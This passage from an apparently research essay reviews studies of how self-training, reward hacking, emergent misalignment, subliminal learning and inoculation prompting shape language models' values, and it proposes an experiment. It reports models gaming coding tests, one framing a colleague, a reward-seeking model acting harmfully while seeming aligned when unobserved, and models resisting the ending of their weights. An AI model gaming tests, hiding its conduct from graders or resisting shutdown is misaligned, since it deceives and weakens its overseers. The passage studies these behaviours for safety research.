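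They then sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept only honest ones and checked them with a second model and by hand, which left 146 examples. The model cheated less than before when they fine-tuned it on these honest examples with the system prompt in place, but it cheated more when they removed the prompt from the same examples.

The prompt had affected the model's reasoning, which was included in the solutions. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Training may have taught the model to think about the tests, which then led it to cheat. The researchers agreed with a reader that training on the code alone would be an informative check.

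The effect also depended on how often a model already cheated. Training on the same examples without the prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

This experiment covers the later steps of the route: generating text under an influence, filtering it, deleting the influence and fine-tuning. But the influence was an instruction rather than a commitment, and the researchers measured the model's behavior rather than its stated values. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

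The reverse procedure has the opposite effect. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* has models write answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains them on those answers under a prompt that permits it. This kept the models from learning sycophancy and several kinds of cheating.

### Does a shift grow from round to round?

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own output over many rounds. An "idempotent" operation has no further effect when repeated. The researchers gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for humanity, then had it write replies and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy wrote the next round's replies. A judge model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers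 counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

Traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote documents instead of chat replies, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In chat, amplification was sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers had planted it with 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing with 26. The researchers then ran the growing case ten more times from the same planted model, changing only the later random choices. None of these reruns reproduced the growth, while five of ten did in the same test for sycophancy. The most amplified models also became less coherent, and one eventually replied almost entirely in lucky emojis.

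The rounds contained no new commitments, so these results don't contradict the worked case. Each model copied the last one, and copying a 60% preference should give 60% again. For the preference to reach 88%, something has to raise it every round.

Another of their experiments did include such a push. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor one reply over another. Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to favor its latest replies over the original model's, and its replies became more optimistic, mystical and effusive over a wide range of settings. Restarting from the original weights each round mostly stopped the increase. They see a risk for companies that keep updating a model on user feedback, since users may consistently reward a trait such as agreeableness.

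*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's prior biases, provided that learning from context approximates Bayesian inference. This seems less reassuring, but the proof concerns biases the model already has, while Roe and colleagues planted new ones. If both are right, a commitment that agrees with a model's existing biases might grow stronger with repeated self-training, and one that opposes them might fade.

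### How faithfully training copies an opinion

The worked case assumes that a model trained on 60% A and 40% B will prefer A 60% of the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that training exaggerates such imbalances. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They scored each trained model by

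$$\text{agreement}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which it gave each group's majority answer. On questions that the training had covered in other words, agreement was further from 0.5 than the training mixture was, in all three models they tested.

Counting only each model's most probable answer probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, since a slight preference on every question would look like complete agreement. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, but it nearly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. On questions the training hadn't covered, opinions moved in the same direction but less far.

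Whether a shift is permanent also depends on later training. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought every version back to the middle. DPO, a form of preference training, moved the models little when the answers were balanced, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. This is consistent with *Value Drifts* (2025), which finds that ordinary fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values and that later preference training rarely changes them.

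An opinion that later training has reversed is easier to change again. In models that had gone through three stages of training, further fine-tuning towards the other party's answers flipped 25% of answers if the model had leaned Republican throughout, but 83% if it had switched from Republican to Democratic. Two models that state the same opinions can therefore differ greatly in how easily further training changes them. If a few rounds of self-training shifted an opinion away from the one earlier training had produced, that shift might be fairly easy to undo.

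### From one lesson to general conduct

Training on one topic can also change a model's answers on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in the original experiment, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. When the same code appeared as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

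Training examples need not be harmful to cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to state unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model also became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. This is one of the few results from training on stated preferences, and it suggests that training a model on its own shifted answers could change more than those answers.

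One explanation is that the model learns what kind of character would write such text, much as it may infer a speaker's opinions from an essay within a conversation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this by identifying a pattern of internal activity that was present before any fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the character is not always the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen training sets, and shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways.

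Training a model on statements about itself can also change its choices. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained five models on descriptions of what they are that didn't mention preferences or actions. Models that learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to end those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, but they often accepted changes to other attributes more readily.

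In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used a model's descriptions of itself to shape its personality. They first trained each model with DPO towards a character, such as a sarcastic or a loving assistant. The model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they fine-tuned it on these. Afterwards, three models from different companies were much more alike in which of about 150 traits they chose to express (the average correlation between their rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87). The models were trained on their own statements of value, but these were meant to reinforce a character that DPO had already instilled. The rise in correlation also reflects both stages of training, so it doesn't show how much the self-descriptions added.

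### When the model earns rewards for cheating

Emergent misalignment experiments usually train a model on text that it didn't write. Reinforcement learning is closer to self-training because the model learns from its own attempts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models that learn to exploit loopholes in coding tasks also misbehave elsewhere. They trained models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on such tasks.

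In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most runs. Misalignment on unrelated tests was usually low, averaging 4% to 6% in the most misaligned runs. In another setting, the models had learned about the loopholes from invented documents. One Olmo model then averaged 12.8% misalignment and framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its comparison model, trained without loopholes, had also drifted towards misalignment. The GPT-OSS models didn't learn to cheat in this setting. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but became less misaligned overall.

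*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found more serious effects in a larger model. The Anthropic researchers trained the model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. It went on to take severely harmful actions in simulations where these would earn a high score. It seemed aligned where no grader was apparent, and ordinary alignment tests barely revealed the problem. Training can therefore change a model's conduct a great deal without much change in what it says when asked about its values. An experiment on self-training would need to measure both.

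### What a filter can't see

Deleting every opinion from the saved conversations and training only on the remaining work might not prevent a lasting shift, because of an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquires the obsession. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and small Qwen and Gemma models. The paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If so, training all the weights might not pass traits on in this way.

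The hidden signal can outweigh what the text says. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with political and religious opinions. Teacher models with opposing views answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets, covering grammar and common sense, general knowledge, or school mathematics, and smaller student models trained on the answers. In every combination they tested, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. The teachers were all Llama models, but the effect also appeared in students from other model families. This matters because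 Azarbal and colleagues expected purely subliminal effects not to carry over to a different base model.

In these experiments, the trait came from a system prompt or from the teacher's weights. An earlier essay or choice could act like the system prompt and might leave traces in the code or summaries that a model writes later in the conversation. Its influence is probably much weaker than that of an instruction to be obsessed with cats, though, and no published study seems to have tested it.

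### Inoculation prompting

Supplying a cause for an answer might make training on it safer, if removing the cause makes it riskier. Two groups introduced a method based on this idea, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. Developers who have to train on flawed data add an instruction to produce the flaw, and remove the instruction when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on solutions to mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered unrelated questions in English, though often still in capitals. Similarly, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, but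 the models still learned the narrow habit in each case.

The instruction has to match the flaw. One that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a similar one that only described writing code for users did not. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions generally protected better during training if they drew out more of the bad behaviour beforehand (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests). Small changes in wording could matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

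Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad behaviour less surprising, which leaves the model less to learn. Suppose a model chooses between secure and insecure code. Training on an insecure example raises its log-odds of writing insecure code by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability it already gave to insecure code. If $p$ is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.10, and the increase shrinks in proportion.

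One result from Wichers and colleagues doesn't fit this neatly. A Qwen model that had not learned to follow instructions never cheated when instructed to, yet the same instructions still protected it during training. The instructions might have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the model's answers. The researchers report no measurement that would show this.

The protection can also depend on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculation on data that leads a model to identify as Hitler. Without inoculation, the model did so 31% of the time on one test. After inoculation, restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The paper presents this as a possible outcome, not the usual one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which adds the protection at an earlier stage of training, found that prompts resembling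 the training prompt increased misalignment, often even when they negated the training prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an argument that any fixed training prompt can tie a trait to that prompt, so a model may seem free of the trait only because the test leaves the prompt out.

Researchers are working on remedies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a variant called stratified inoculation left less of the unwanted trait than the standard method in all 36 comparisons, when models were tested on prompts that should not have elicited it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training in which the model sees the old instruction but learns to answer as it would have without that instruction.

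### An excuse for the model?

Inoculation resembles the $20 payment in the peg-turning experiment. Like the payment, the instruction gives an outside reason for the act, and the model learns to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious. The security course in the original emergent misalignment experiment is an even closer match, because it gave an innocent reason for writing the same code. This is only an analogy, since neither Tan and colleagues nor Wichers and colleagues use the comparison to explain their method.

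The comparison between payment and inoculation prompts is imperfect. Money can excuse almost any act, but an inoculation prompt has to describe the particular flaw, and calling the assistant evil hardly excuses what it does. The human evidence is also weaker than the evidence on models, since the payment experiment was small and the 39-laboratory replication found no effect of choice. Self-perception theory may apply to models better than dissonance theory does, because Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the apparent malice in the training examples.

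This suggests keeping the commitment essay in self-training examples. The essay would then account for the shifted rating, just as the system prompt in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment accounted for the talk of passing tests. The model would probably still shift its ratings after writing such essays, and training on the essays might have other effects.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested the full sequence, in which a commitment shifts a model's answers and training on those answers changes its weights. Researchers could test it with an open-weight model, first measuring its opinions on policy questions in fresh contexts. They would then have it write essays on those questions, assigning the side at random so that its existing preferences could not determine what it argued. After each essay they would collect ratings, and then fine-tune separate copies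 of the original model on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | What they would test |
|---|---|
| Ratings after the model's own essay, with the essay removed | Whether the shift reaches the weights |
| Ratings after the same essay under another author's name, with the essay removed | How much of the shift depends on ownership |
| Ratings after an essay on an unrelated subject, with the essay removed | What training on ratings does by itself |
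| Ratings after the model's own essay, with the essay kept | Whether keeping the cause contains the shift |
| Ratings from fresh contexts, selected to have the same average as the shifted ones | Whether anything passes on besides the numbers |

The researchers would then test each copy in fresh contexts, using new wordings, related policies and tasks that require it to act, such as dividing a budget. They should also include prompts that resemble the original essay request, in case the shift now appears only with such prompts. Each condition would need many training runs, because Roe and colleagues often got different results when they changed only the random seed.

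A test for compounding would have each new model write new essays on the same side, then use its ratings to train the next model. Suppose one essay moved a 50% preference to 60%, as in the worked case. If the preference was still near 60% after five rounds, training would have only copied the first shift, whereas a preference near 88% would mean that each round's commitments had added to the shift.
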